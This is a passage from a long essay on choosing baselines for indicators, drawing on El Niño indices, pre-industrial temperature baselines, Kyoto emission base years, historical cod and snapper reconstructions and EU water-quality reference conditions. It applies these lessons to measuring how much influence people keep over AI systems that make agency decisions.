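The new index, however, can't show how warm the Pacific is in absolute terms, which matters to corals and to anyone forecasting a season's temperatures. It also removes part of the warming El Niño causes, because El Niño warms other tropical seas too. That shared warming is fairly predictable in the first half of the year, and without it, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes for those months fell by about 0.1 to 0.3. If the Niño 3.4 region and the rest of the tropics begin to warm at very different rates, NOAA will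 have to reconsider the method.

Whether the strong El Niño of 2026 counts as a record depends on the baseline. Hausfather (2026) calculated daily values for mid-September with different reference points in *‘Super El Niño’ reaches ‘remarkable’ all-time record*. Against a rolling thirty-year average, the event, at 3.07°C, tied the 2015 record of 3.08°C. Against the fixed 1991–2020 average, it had already set a new record. Relative to the rest of the tropics, it was about 0.7°C below the 1982–83 record, though that record was set only in late December.

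*UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* (Dixon, 2026) reports that by early December WMO's secretary-general was calling the 2026 El Niño the strongest since modern measurements began in 1950. The latest three-month value on NOAA's relative index, for August to October, was 2.0°C. In November, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave the event about a 60% chance of setting a record on that index by reaching at least 2.5°C.

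A similar subtraction would be risky when measuring human influence. If an auditor compares each government agency with the average of all agencies, the comparison will show which ones have lost control faster. But if all of them lose control at the same rate, every agency will score zero every year.

### Matching the baseline to the question

A rolling baseline is better for catching sudden departures because it removes the slow trend, so a bad year stands out even late in a long decline. The window should be long enough to smooth out ordinary variation. If the rate at which staff overturn an AI system's decisions normally moves by 3 percentage points from year to year, the previous year alone is a poor comparison, and an average of the previous five years would be steadier.

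Measuring accumulated loss requires a fixed baseline, because the gap from a rolling baseline stops growing once a steady decline has lasted longer than the window. The gap from a fixed baseline may become so large that it hides this year's change, but adding higher grades or a second series can address this.

For physical harm, the threshold should be the level at which damage begins, and it should move only when there is evidence that whatever is at risk has adapted. People's reactions are not enough evidence of this, since unusual heat kept worsening the mood of Americans on Twitter after they stopped remarking on it. For human influence over a system, the threshold is the point at which people can no longer correct the system, and a designer has to find it by testing.

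Most indicators are used to answer more than one of these questions, so publishing two series is often best. In the earlier example, where the share of overturned decisions falls steadily from 30% to 5% over 25 years, the final year's report could state that the share is 3 points below the average of the previous five years and 25 points below its starting value. The first figure shows that nothing unusual happened that year, and the second shows that most of the original share has gone. Weather agencies already do this. NOAA still updates the old El Niño index for those who need continuity. It also planned to give temperatures against both kinds of baseline in its New England ecosystem report from 2023, using "heatwave" only for the rolling one.

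Two series also allow an agency to quote whichever looks better. To prevent this, the designer should give them different names, print them side by side and decide in advance what each will trigger. A large rolling gap might lead to an investigation within weeks, and a large fixed gap to a review of whether the AI system should keep its role. A new indicator will have only the fixed series until there are enough years of data to fill the rolling window. Satellite measurements of the sea surface began in the early 1980s, so scientists who use a baseline of the previous thirty years can identify marine heatwaves in them only from 2012 onward. With a five-year window the wait is much shorter, provided someone records and keeps the first year's value.

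## Choosing the starting period: pre-industrial temperature and emission base years

A fixed baseline needs a starting date, and climate policy is the best-documented case of choosing one. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They did not say which years counted as pre-industrial. Warming is now so close to 1.5°C that whether the world has passed that limit can depend on which years are used as the baseline.

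### Why the IPCC starts in 1850

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the average temperature of 1850–1900 as a stand-in for pre-industrial conditions. According to *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming…* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026), the IPCC chose those years partly because the global temperature datasets it uses begin then. Before 1850, nearly all weather stations on land were in Europe, and most readings at sea came from the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. *Young People's Burden* (2016) prefers a later period, 1880–1920, because coverage was nearly global by then.

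The IPCC defines the pre-industrial era as the centuries before about 1750 and measures the heating effect of greenhouse gases from that year. It measures the resulting warming from a century or more later, but it does not claim that people had no effect on the climate before 1850.

In the first hundred years of that gap, greenhouse gases in the atmosphere increased by 2.5%, according to Report Earth's *New revelations in very old climate data*. The IPCC's best estimate is that the world warmed by 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, and that people caused about the same amount of warming. But its range for the total change runs from 0.1°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming. Volcanic eruptions cooled the 1880s and 1890s and may have canceled some of the early human-caused warming, so the pre-industrial temperature could have been slightly above or below the 1850–1900 average.

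Governments knew before the Paris Agreement that "pre-industrial" was difficult to define. The final draft of an IPCC report in 2013 called 1850–1900 "pre-industrial", and governments deleted the term when they approved the text. Two years later they used the term in the Agreement without defining it.

### Earlier starting periods

Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature since the Preindustrial Period*, chose 1720–1800 as their pre-industrial period because it came before large-scale industry and natural influences on the climate were similar to today's. They ruled out the years before 1720, when the sun had been unusually quiet and large eruptions had cooled the planet, and the years after 1800 for similar reasons, including the eruption of Tambora in 1815.

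Few thermometer records survive from 1720–1800, so Hawkins and colleagues estimated the global temperature for that period indirectly. One method used long local records, such as the one for central England, which covers 0.005% of the Earth's surface but has followed the global average closely over the decades. They calculated how local and global temperatures were related after 1850 and applied that relationship to the earlier local records. In another method, they related global temperature since 1850 to greenhouse gases, solar activity, volcanic eruptions and other influences, then used earlier data on those influences to estimate the temperature. They concluded that 1720–1800 was about 0.05°C cooler than 1850–1900, a difference that was not statistically significant.

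Jarvis and Forster (2024), in *Estimated human-induced warming from a linear temperature and atmospheric CO2 relationship*, used air trapped in Antarctic ice, which shows that carbon dioxide stayed at around 280 parts per million until 1700. Since 1850, global temperature has risen almost in a straight line with carbon dioxide, by about 1.06°C for every 100 parts per million. Jarvis and Forster extended this line back to 280 parts per million, where human-caused warming should be zero. In 2023, the concentration was 142 parts per million above that level, which gives 1.49 ± 0.11°C of warming. With 1850–1900 as the baseline, the same method gives 1.31°C.

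The narrow margin of error depends on the straight line also holding before 1850, a period without good global temperature data to check it against. Methane, soot and other pollutants affect temperature too, and Jarvis and Forster concede that the line may be straight by coincidence. *We passed 1.5C of human-caused warming this year*, a popular account from the University of Leeds, says the 1850–1900 baseline makes the warming that governments negotiate over "an underestimate". The IPCC's best estimate also suggests that this baseline misses some warming, but its range for early human-caused warming begins at zero.

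The highest estimate comes from a 2024 study by Malcolm McCulloch and colleagues, who used the chemistry of long-lived Caribbean sponges to reconstruct past sea temperatures. They concluded that the world had warmed by about 1.7°C by 2020, roughly half a degree more than the IPCC's figure. But the sponges all grew in one small part of the Caribbean, and one place can warm earlier or faster than the planet as a whole. Thorne and colleagues accept the sponge record as regional evidence of some early warming, but not as evidence that the world has passed the Paris limit.

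Morice, Berry and colleagues extend the thermometer record back to 1781 in *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change*. They use air temperatures measured on ships, which are more plentiful for the early years than water temperatures. The National Oceanography Centre notes that this record varies much more before 1850, partly because readings are sparse and partly because large volcanic eruptions cooled the planet. The global average for a single year between 1800 and 1850 is uncertain by about 0.6°C, several times more than the difference most of these studies are meant to measure. Averaging over decades reduces random errors, but not errors that all the early readings share.

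### What the choice does to the date

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming since 1850–1900 at 1.37°C in 2025, increasing by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030, and each 0.1°C added by using an earlier baseline period brings that date forward by almost four years. The dates below come from adding each baseline's estimated difference from 1850–1900 to the 2025 figure and assuming a constant rate of warming.

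| Starting period | Basis | Added warming | Human-caused warming reaches 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1900 | Thermometers | None | About 2030 |
| 1720–1800 | Hawkins and colleagues | 0.05°C | About 2028 |
| Around 1750 | IPCC estimate | 0.1°C | About 2026 |
| Before 1700 | Jarvis and Forster | 0.18°C | About 2023 |
| 1700s to about 1860 | Caribbean sponges | 0.5°C | Early 2010s |

None of these dates is precise. The likely range for human-caused warming in 2025, 1.1 to 1.7°C, is wider than any difference in the table. The pace of warming matters more than most of the baselines. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the European Union's Copernicus climate service projected that the world would pass 1.5°C in March 2045. *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030* reports that the service now projects a date as early as 2030.

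Thorne and colleagues calculate that a baseline earlier than 1850–1900 would add about 0.1°C to estimated warming but even more to the uncertainty. They recommend keeping that period for now, although they think it probably doesn't represent true pre-industrial conditions.

Changing the starting period also does not make any damage happen sooner. Scientists usually estimate damage relative to temperatures in a recent period with good records. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, some harm begins when the world is 0.90°C warmer than in 1981–2010. In an older dataset, 1981–2010 is 0.60°C warmer than 1850–1900, so the harm begins at 1.50°C of total warming. In a newer dataset, the difference is 0.71°C, so the harm begins at 1.61°C of total warming, but at the same actual temperature.

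Anyone who moves the start of a series should also recalculate the limits measured from it. If governments kept the 1.5°C limit but measured warming from an earlier period, they would tighten the target without having decided to, and measuring from a later period would loosen it.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest restating the limits relative to a recent period such as 1986–2005. If that period was 0.61°C warmer than 1850–1900, as the IPCC estimated in 2013, a limit of 2°C would become 1.39°C. This would avoid the argument about the eighteenth century, and scientists could tell more precisely when the world crossed the limit. But people might mistake the smaller number for the total and forget the earlier 0.61°C. WMO gets most of the benefit without this risk by measuring each year against 1981–2010 and then adding 0.69°C, the IPCC's estimate of the warming up to that period.

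### Deciding what counts as the present

Even with an agreed starting period, scientists have to decide how to measure warming today. A single year is a poor guide, because a strong El Niño or La Niña can make it up to 0.2°C warmer or cooler, according to Carbon Brief's *What record global heat means for breaching the 1.5C warming limit*. The world was 1.51°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2024 and 1.39°C above it in 2025, so anyone relying on single years would have concluded that warming passed the 1.5°C limit and then fell back below it a year later.

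The IPCC dates the crossing of 1.5°C to the middle of the first twenty-year period whose average warming exceeds that level. Averaging over twenty years removes most of the natural variation, but scientists can't confirm the date until about ten years afterward. If the period were 2020–2039, the crossing would fall around 2030, and scientists could not confirm it until the end of 2039.

An average of the latest ten years is available immediately, but it lags behind a rising series. The average for 2016–2025 was 1.26°C, which is 0.13°C below the figure for 2025 alone.

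Trend estimates avoid the delay by using statistics or climate models to remove natural variation, or by extending the recent trend into the future. The 1.37°C figure for human-caused warming in 2025 is one such estimate. Thorne and colleagues combined several methods and put total long-term warming at 1.40°C at the end of 2024, with a range of 1.23 to 1.58°C. Trend estimates are the most useful for decisions that can't wait, but they depend on a model, and two competent teams may get different results.

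A single hot year can still serve as a warning. *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within the 20-year period that will reach the Paris Agreement limit* (2025) finds that, without very stringent emission cuts, the first year above 1.5°C falls within the first twenty-year period to average 1.5°C. In that case, the period already includes 2024, the first year above 1.5°C. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, cites a WMO forecast of a 75% chance that the 2026–2030 average will exceed 1.5°C.

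### Base years for emissions

Countries also need a starting point, called a base year, for measuring their promised emissions cuts, and they have been able to choose one that suits them. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 120 in 2005, and plans to emit 72 in 2030. That is a cut of 28% from 1990 or 40% from 2005, although the atmosphere receives 72 units either way. A country whose emissions fell between 1990 and 2005 could claim a larger cut by using 1990.

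The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding emission limits, used 1990 as the base year for most countries. This suited the European Union, whose emissions fell in the early 1990s as East German industry collapsed and Britain switched from coal to gas. The EU still uses 1990. Canada now promises to cut emissions by 40–45% from 2005 levels by 2030. Its emissions rose by about a quarter between 1990 and 2005, so the lower end of that promise is a cut of about 25% from 1990 levels. Japan uses 2013, when its emissions were near a record high because it had shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident.

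Countries can also negotiate over what to count in the base year. A clause in the Kyoto Protocol let countries with net emissions from land use in 1990 add land-clearing emissions to their base year. Australia cleared a lot of land in 1990 but much less by 1997, so the clause raised its starting figure and allowed its other emissions to rise.

The former Soviet states gained the most from the 1990 base year. Russia and Ukraine promised only to keep their average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level. Their economies had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, and by the time negotiators met in Kyoto their emissions were far below that level. The treaty still gave them allowances based on 1990, and they could sell whatever they didn't use. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air", because a buyer could emit more without the seller cutting its own emissions. By common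 estimates, countries ended the period with surplus allowances for about 13 billion tonnes, much of it held by Russia and Ukraine.

In 2012, negotiators tried to prevent new surpluses by adding a recent reference point to the old one. They agreed on an amendment to cancel any part of a country's 2013–2020 allowance above its average emissions in 2008–2010. But Russia took no target for 2013–2020, and the amendment came into force only on the last day of that period.

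The choice of base year can also affect who pays for past damage. An earlier base year includes more of the emissions of countries that industrialized first, such as Britain, so those countries have a reason to prefer a later one.

### Setting a start date for a new indicator

The 1850–1900 baseline is partly arbitrary, but it works because scientists are open about what it is, have measurements for it and use it consistently. An agency that begins to measure human influence over its AI systems in 2027 could do the same. It should call the baseline "2027" rather than "before AI", since people may already have lost some influence by then. It can estimate that earlier loss separately, with its own range of uncertainty, as the IPCC does for earlier warming, without changing the measured series.

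The agency should also keep the original records, because estimates of warming can change even when the reference period stays the same. In 2018, the IPCC estimated human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0°C. Forster and colleagues, using newer data and methods, get 1.12°C for the same year. They could separate this revision from real warming because they could repeat the old calculation.

An agency that wants to show it has kept control of its AI systems will benefit from a late baseline. In the earlier example, the share of decisions that people overturn falls from 30% to 5% over 25 years. If the agency measures from the tenth year, when the share is 20%, it can report a loss of 15 points instead of 25. A critic might choose a year when the share happened to be unusually high. To limit both temptations, someone other than the agency should choose the baseline period before seeing the results,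 and the period should cover several years where records allow.

If the agency must also keep the share above some fraction of its starting level, an unusually low start makes that requirement easier to meet. Russia and Ukraine gained from a high start because their limit was a ceiling, whereas this one is a floor. Suppose staff check every decision during a trial and overturn 30%, but would overturn 20% in normal use. If the rule lets the share fall by half, the minimum would be 15% with the trial as the baseline and 10% with normal use as the baseline. The agency would have an incentive to record the baseline when staff were least attentive.

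## Reconstructing a reference state nobody measured

A decline is often well under way before anyone starts to measure it. A baseline set at the first measurement then leaves out everything lost earlier. Some ecologists estimate the earlier state from logbooks, photographs, bones and other traces. Others estimate a reference condition, the state an ecosystem of a given type would have with little or no human disturbance. Since 2000, European Union law has required governments to estimate reference conditions for their rivers, lakes and coastal waters.

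Longer records tend to show larger losses. McClenachan's *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* cites a comparison of green turtle populations. Every population that scientists had observed for at least 40 years had fallen below 40% of its historical size, whereas estimates for populations with shorter records varied widely. Scientists may have started monitoring some populations earlier because they already knew those populations were in trouble, which would exaggerate the pattern.

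### What old sources record

None of these sources gives the size of a past population directly, so researchers have to convert what they find into an estimate, and each conversion leaves some bias.

| Source | What it records | How researchers convert it | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | Daily catch, place and fishing effort | Fit a population model to the falling catch rate | Catch rates may not fall in step with fish numbers |
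| Catch records | Fish brought ashore | Divide the catch by the fishing effort | Effort is often unknown, and nobody counted discarded fish |
| Photographs | Species and size of the fish on display | Measure the fish against an object of known size | People photograph their best catches |
| Archaeological remains | What people caught and ate | Estimate fish size from bone size, or analyze the bone's chemistry | People chose where to fish, and fragile bones decay |
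| Sediment | Shells, pollen and chemicals in dated layers | Apply relationships found in modern waters | Layers mix, and dates are uncertain |
| Growth rings | Growth and chemistry over an animal's or tree's life | Match each ring's chemistry or width to conditions at the time | Age and health also affect growth and chemistry |

Catch records, such as port ledgers and tax returns, often cover more years and places than logbooks. But landings can rise while a stock shrinks if more boats go out or their gear improves. Without some measure of fishing effort, catch records are better evidence of fishing activity than of stock size.

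Sediment can extend a record back to before people wrote anything down. Lake mud contains the glassy shells of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Some species do best in clean water and others in water rich in phosphorus. Researchers count the species in modern lakes with known phosphorus levels, work out which mix goes with which level, and use this to estimate past levels from the shells in older layers. The method assumes that each species does best at the same phosphorus levels now as it did then.

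### Cod on the Scotian Shelf

Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues (2005), in *The history of ocean resources*, estimated how much cod lived in 1852 on the Scotian Shelf, a group of fishing banks south of Nova Scotia. They used the daily logs of schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, which survive almost complete for 1852–1859. The logs cover 236 vessels that fished only on the shelf and 90 that spent part of the season there. The Beverly crews also recorded 1,313 vessels from other ports that they spoke to at sea.

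The captains had little reason to falsify their figures. Fishermen were paid by the number of fish they landed, merchants bought the catch by weight, and a federal subsidy depended on vessel size. Captains also told each other their catches when they met, so historians can sometimes check one log against another.

To turn the logs into a population estimate, the researchers used the fact that catches become smaller as a stock runs down. Imagine an angler who catches ten fish an hour in a pond. After the angler has removed 200 fish, the rate is eight an hour. If the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish, the 200 were a fifth of the original population, so the pond started with 1,000. In symbols,

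catch rate = *k* × (*N* − *C*)

where *N* is the original number of fish, *C* is the number removed and *k* is a constant that depends on the angler and the pond.

The Beverly schooners' catch per day, adjusted for vessel size, fell by more than half between 1852 and 1859. Rosenberg and colleagues added up the whole fleet's catch and fitted a version of this formula that allows for births and natural deaths. It gives older catches less weight because some of those fish would since have died anyway. They assumed that three-quarters of the vessels without logs fished the shelf all season and caught as much as the Beverly schooners, which were of similar size.

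They estimated that the shelf held 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. At the time of the study, it held less than 50,000 tonnes, about 4% as much. Adult cod made up only about 3,000 tonnes, which would have fitted into 16 of the old schooners.

Leaving out the 90 part-time vessels lowers the estimate by only 4,000 tonnes. The estimate depends far more on biological assumptions that researchers cannot settle from logbooks.

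| Assumption | Estimate for 1852 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: natural death rate of 0.2 a year, matched by new fish | 1.26 |
| Natural death rate of 0.3 | 0.95 |
| New fish arrive 25% faster than fish die naturally | 0.93 |
| New fish arrive 25% more slowly than fish die naturally | 1.94 |

Even the lowest of these is almost twenty times the recent stock. Several other choices, if anything, make the estimated decline too small. Nova Scotia's inshore boats left no comparable records, so their catch is missing, and the large hooks of the 1850s rarely caught young cod, which the modern figure includes. But captains look for the best spots, which can keep catch rates high while a stock shrinks. If this happened, cod numbers fell by more than the catch rate did, so the fleet had removed a larger share of the stock and the original stock was smaller than the model suggests.

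Other scientists used a separate method and data from the late twentieth century to reach a similar estimate, calculating that the shelf could support about 1.15 million tonnes of cod. The agreement makes a large error less likely, but neither figure describes an unfished sea, because people had fished there commercially since at least 1539.

The result matters for deciding when a stock has recovered. Many people in New England argued that nearby cod stocks would be fully rebuilt once they returned to 1980s levels. On the Scotian Shelf, cod peaked in the 1980s at nearly 300,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the estimate for 1852.

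### Trophy fish at Key West

Photographs can fill a shorter gap. Scientific data on reef fish in the Florida Keys begin around 1979, but a professional photographer in Key West had been photographing charter-boat catches since 1956. After each trip, the crew hung the largest fish on a board so that passengers could pose with them and the captain could advertise the next trip.

McClenachan measured the fish in these pictures against the board, whose height had not changed, and converted length to weight with standard formulas for each species. Photographs of the same two companies' catches in 2007 provided the comparison. Across the combined set of 1,275 fish, average weight fell from 19.9 kg in 1956–1960 to 2.3 kg in 2007, a drop of 88%.

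Most of the decline came from a change in species. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up 66% of the displayed weight. By 2007, 72% of the displayed fish were snappers, which averaged less than 40 cm in length. Within most groups the fish did not become significantly smaller, but the average length of sharks fell from 195 cm to 91 cm. Both shark figures come from fewer than twenty sharks.

Part of the change is due to fishing law. Fishers have had to release goliath groupers since 1990 and Nassau groupers since 1997, so neither could appear on the board in 2007, however many were in the water. McClenachan excluded the protected species from every year's data and still found a significant decline. Season is a smaller problem because, although the 2007 pictures come only from January and August and August fish tend to be small, only 45 of the 410 fish were from August.

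The pictures are weaker evidence about how many fish lived on the reef. Crews hung up only the largest fish, and many early photographs also show piles of smaller ones below the board. Fishing had already affected the reef by the 1950s, because commercial boats had taken sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and large groupers since at least the 1880s.

While the fish shrank, the price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day in 2007 dollars. The number of trips and the number of passengers per trip also did not change significantly from 1982 to 2006. McClenachan takes this as a sign that anglers' baselines had shifted. Some passengers may simply have been paying for a day at sea, but either way, customer demand did not reveal the decline.

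### Snapper ear bones in New Zealand

Fish have small ear bones that grow a little every day and take up chemicals, such as barium, from the surrounding water. Barium is more plentiful in estuaries than in the open sea, so a laser run from the center of the bone to its edge can show whether a fish spent its youth in an estuary.

Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, analyzed 213 ear bones of New Zealand snapper. The oldest came from middens, the heaps of shells and bones that Māori communities left after meals. The researchers compared the bones' chemical profiles using dynamic time warping, a method first developed for speech recognition. It stretches or compresses two sequences to align them as closely as possible, which makes it possible to match the same word spoken at different speeds, or the same move from estuary to sea by fish that grew at different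 rates. The researchers then sorted the profiles into two groups, one of which had high barium early in life, a sign that those fish grew up in an estuary.

| Period | Ear bones | Share with the estuary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th century | 15 | 80% |
| 15th century | 43 | 95% |
| 17th–18th century | 5 | 100% |
| 1975 | 20 | 50% |
| 2016–2020 | 130 | 30% |

The proposed cause is soil that washed into estuaries as settlers cleared land, clouding the water and smothering the seagrass where young snapper live. Between 1870 and 1911, the area of land in productive use in New Zealand roughly doubled. Lilkendey and colleagues therefore call the country's industrial revolution a "tipping point". That date fits the history of land use, but the study has no ear bones from between the eighteenth century and 1975, so the change could have come at any time in between, gradually or all at once.

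The two groups also overlap heavily, scoring 0.05 on a standard measure of separation where 1 means completely distinct and 0 means overlapping. The difference between the middens and today is large enough to be convincing about the direction of change, but the exact percentages depend on where the method draws the boundary between the groups, which is unclear. Differences in where people fished could also affect the comparison. The modern sites overlap with traditional Māori fishing grounds, which reduces this problem, but nobody recorded exactly where the 1975 fish came from.

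### Reference conditions in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), known as the Water Framework Directive, made reconstruction a routine administrative task. It required member states to aim for "good" status in all their waters within 15 years, with extensions in some cases. To judge whether a river has good status, a government first has to establish what the river would be like with almost no human disturbance.

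A cold mountain stream naturally has fewer species than a slow lowland river, so one standard for both would be unfair. Governments therefore sort their waters into types, using natural features such as altitude, size and geology, and set reference conditions for each type. They can do so in four ways:

- **Undisturbed sites.** Biologists survey waters of the same type that people have hardly affected. This is the most direct method, but in densely settled lowlands few such sites remain, and accepting the least damaged ones builds a shifted baseline into the standard.
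- **Models.** Analysts predict which species should live at a site from its natural features. The prediction depends on the sites used to build the model.
- **Historical data.** Old surveys, museum collections and sediment can show which species lived there before, with the biases already described.
- **Expert judgment.** The directive allows this where the other methods fail. Experts who agree may still share a starting point that is too late, as the Florida reef scientists may have done.

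### The ecological quality ratio

Biologists then compare the river as it is with its reference condition:

ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ reference value

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, with values near 1 for a nearly undisturbed river. If surveyors find 12 taxa (species or larger groups) of insects, snails and other invertebrates in a type of stream that should have 20, the ratio is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. For measures that rise with pollution, such as the amount of algae, analysts invert the fraction so that a low ratio still means a damaged river.

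Governments divide this scale into five classes. The European Union defines them in words, by how far plants and animals deviate from undisturbed conditions, and leaves the numerical boundaries to be set for each method. The ranges below assume classes of equal width.

| Class | Deviation from undisturbed conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High | None or very minor | 0.8 to 1 |
| Good | Slight | 0.6 to 0.8 |
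| Moderate | Moderate | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Poor | Major | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Bad | Severe | 0 to 0.2 |

With these boundaries, the stream with 12 taxa only just counts as good, and an error in the reference value could easily move the stream to another class. If the true reference were 25 taxa, the ratio would be 0.48 and the stream would be moderate. If biologists had set the reference from damaged streams with only 15 taxa, the ratio would be 0.8 and the stream would be in the top class. Dividing by a reference makes different rivers comparable, but it also hides how uncertain the reference is, so a careful report would give a range for the ratio.

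### Intercalibration

Each country has its own survey methods, so a ratio of 0.6 in one may not mean the same as 0.6 in another. A government could also meet its targets by setting easy boundaries. The directive therefore requires intercalibration, in which countries with similar waters check that their boundaries between high and good status, and between good and moderate, represent the same amount of damage.

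For example, two countries might apply both their methods to the same set of rivers. Country A sets the lower limit of "good" at 0.70 and country B at 0.60. The different limits are acceptable if the same rivers pass under both methods. But if rivers that barely pass under B's method score only about 0.60 under A's, B has the more lenient standard and should raise its limit.

The agreed boundaries then have legal force. The latest are in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721*, which replaced a set from 2018. Intercalibration can reveal that one country's boundaries differ from its neighbors', but it is much less likely to reveal an error they all share, such as a reference that every country took from rivers already in decline.

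### One-out-all-out and heavily modified waters

Surveyors usually assess pollutants and several groups of organisms in each river, such as fish, plants and invertebrates. Under the one-out-all-out rule, the worst result determines the grade. A river rated good for plants and invertebrates but poor for fish has poor ecological status. Its overall status is the worse of its ecological and chemical status.

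The rule prevents a government from offsetting a missing fish population with healthy plants. It also hides improvement, because the river's grade doesn't change if plants and invertebrates recover from poor to good while fish stay poor. And it produces false alarms, because each extra test could wrongly fail the river. If a river is good on all five elements, and each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the river will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

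A government may designate a river as heavily modified if restoring it would seriously harm shipping, flood protection, power generation or a similar use, and if no option that is significantly better for the environment could reasonably provide the same benefit. The goal then becomes good ecological potential, which is judged against the best condition the river could reach with its dam or harbor in place, rather than against a natural river. Governments must give their reasons and review them every six years. The changed reference makes the goal achievable, but a lenient designation can let a failing river pass even though its condition hasn't changed.

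### Results and the dispute over revision

According to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amends the water laws, 40% of surface water bodies had good or high ecological status and 38% had good chemical status in figures member states reported in 2021. A water body needs both to be in good status overall, so at most 38% can have met that standard. Groundwater was in better condition, as about 75% of its area had good chemical status and 90% had good quantitative status.

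Some conditions have improved despite these figures. Old, widespread contamination, especially with mercury, keeps many waters in the failing class even where other pollutants have declined, and some plant and animal groups have partly recovered. The 2026 amendment keeps the one-out-all-out rule but provides for indicators of progress on each element, which governments will report in a common format. This is a sensible change because it lets readers see progress on individual elements without making the overall grade less strict.

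The amendment adds pollutants and tightens some limits, but it also allows certain projects to temporarily harm a water body or to move polluted water and sediment elsewhere. In *EU Parliament backs new water pollution rules*, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, objects that these exemptions weaken the directive's ban on deterioration. It also criticizes the deadline for the new pollution limits, which is 2039 but can be extended to 2045.

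A larger dispute concerns the directive itself. In December 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the directive, partly in response to complaints from mining and metals companies (Abnett, *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws*, 2026). In September 2026, environmental groups complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026) accuses the Commission of failing to gather evidence before announcing the revision. That month, Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* cited two sources saying that the Commission's president was considering a broader water law and would drop the targeted revision. The Commission would not confirm this.

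Some evidence supports revision. A 2019 review found that more than half of Europe's water bodies had exemptions from the directive's goals, which suggests that the goals are hard to meet. But the same review judged the directive broadly fit for purpose and attributed slow progress partly to slow implementation and a lack of money, neither of which is a fault in the reference conditions.

### Whether the past is a sensible reference

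A deeper objection is that no past state deserves this authority. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) warn that people who are shocked by present damage may imagine a "pristine" past that never existed. Indigenous peoples tended many natural-looking landscapes for thousands of years, and colonial governments used the idea of untouched nature to justify taking that land. Choosing a baseline also implies that earlier changes don't count. The oldest snapper in the New Zealand study, for example, are known only because people caught and ate them, at a time when settlers from Polynesia were already clearing forests.

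It may also be impossible to restore a past state. Rosenberg and colleagues ask where the productivity that once sustained so many cod has gone. Other species may have taken the cod's place, or the whole ecosystem may have become less productive. In the second case, even a fishing ban would not bring back 1.26 million tonnes of cod. Climate change makes it more likely that past states cannot be restored, because a river that has warmed by two degrees may no longer suit the species that lived there in 1900.

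These are good reasons not to turn a past state directly into a target, but it can still be used to measure loss. The 1852 estimate shows how much cod has gone, whether or not it can return. Policymakers can then set a target with the present climate and other uses in mind, as European law does when it sets "good" rather than "high" status as the goal.

Recovered baselines have also led to practical decisions that did not depend on the earlier state being pristine. Alleway and colleagues describe how historical research revealed that oyster reefs had once been widespread along southern Australia and had almost entirely disappeared. Public and private funding followed, and Alleway and colleagues count more than 40 projects to restore shellfish reefs by 2023. In eastern Australia, fisheries scientists moved the start of their snapper estimates back by up to 60 years.

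When the climate is changing, it helps to calculate the ratio twice. Suppose warming removes four of the 20 expected taxa even from undisturbed streams. A stream with 12 taxa would then score 0.75 against the updated reference and 0.60 against the original. The higher score shows how much damage local managers could repair, and the lower one shows the total change. Biologists should update the reference only when undisturbed streams have changed. If they updated it because most streams had lost species, they would be treating pollution as part of the climate.

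### Recovering past human influence

An agency that adopted AI before it measured anything could search its archives in the same way. It needs a quantity that existed both before and after adoption, such as how often a citizen's objection led staff to change a decision. Old case files may contain this, but if an office kept only disputed cases, its files would overstate how often staff changed decisions. The agency could correct for this if it knew how many decisions it made in total. It should also check whether the people who kept the records had any reason to falsify them, as the historians did with the schooner logs. It should publish a range instead of a single figure.

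The result should be specific to the type of decision, because staff may rarely change a parking fine but often change a disability assessment, even where no AI is involved. If citizens' objections used to succeed in 20% of disability cases and now succeed in 12%, the ratio is 0.6, as it was for the stream. As with overturned decisions, the fall may only mean that staff have fewer mistakes to correct, so the agency would have to re-examine a sample of rejected objections before treating 0.6 as a loss of influence.

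The one-out-all-out rule may suit human influence better than it suits rivers. Healthy plants are valuable even in a river without fish, but an official who understands an AI system's decision and has the authority to reverse it still has no influence without time to act. When every element is necessary, the weakest should set the overall grade, because an average would hide the missing one. The agency should still publish the result for each element, both to show progress and because a single mistaken test could otherwise fail the whole system.

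## Keeping a long series comparable: rebasing and chain-linking

Even a well-chosen baseline becomes hard to use when the things it measures change. Anyone comparing a country's output in 1990 with today's has to decide how to count smartphones, which nobody sold then. An indicator of human influence will have the same problem, because AI systems make kinds of decisions that did not exist when the series began. Statisticians who measure gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, have worked on this problem for decades. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is the sixth version of their international manual.

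### Changing the reference year or the weights

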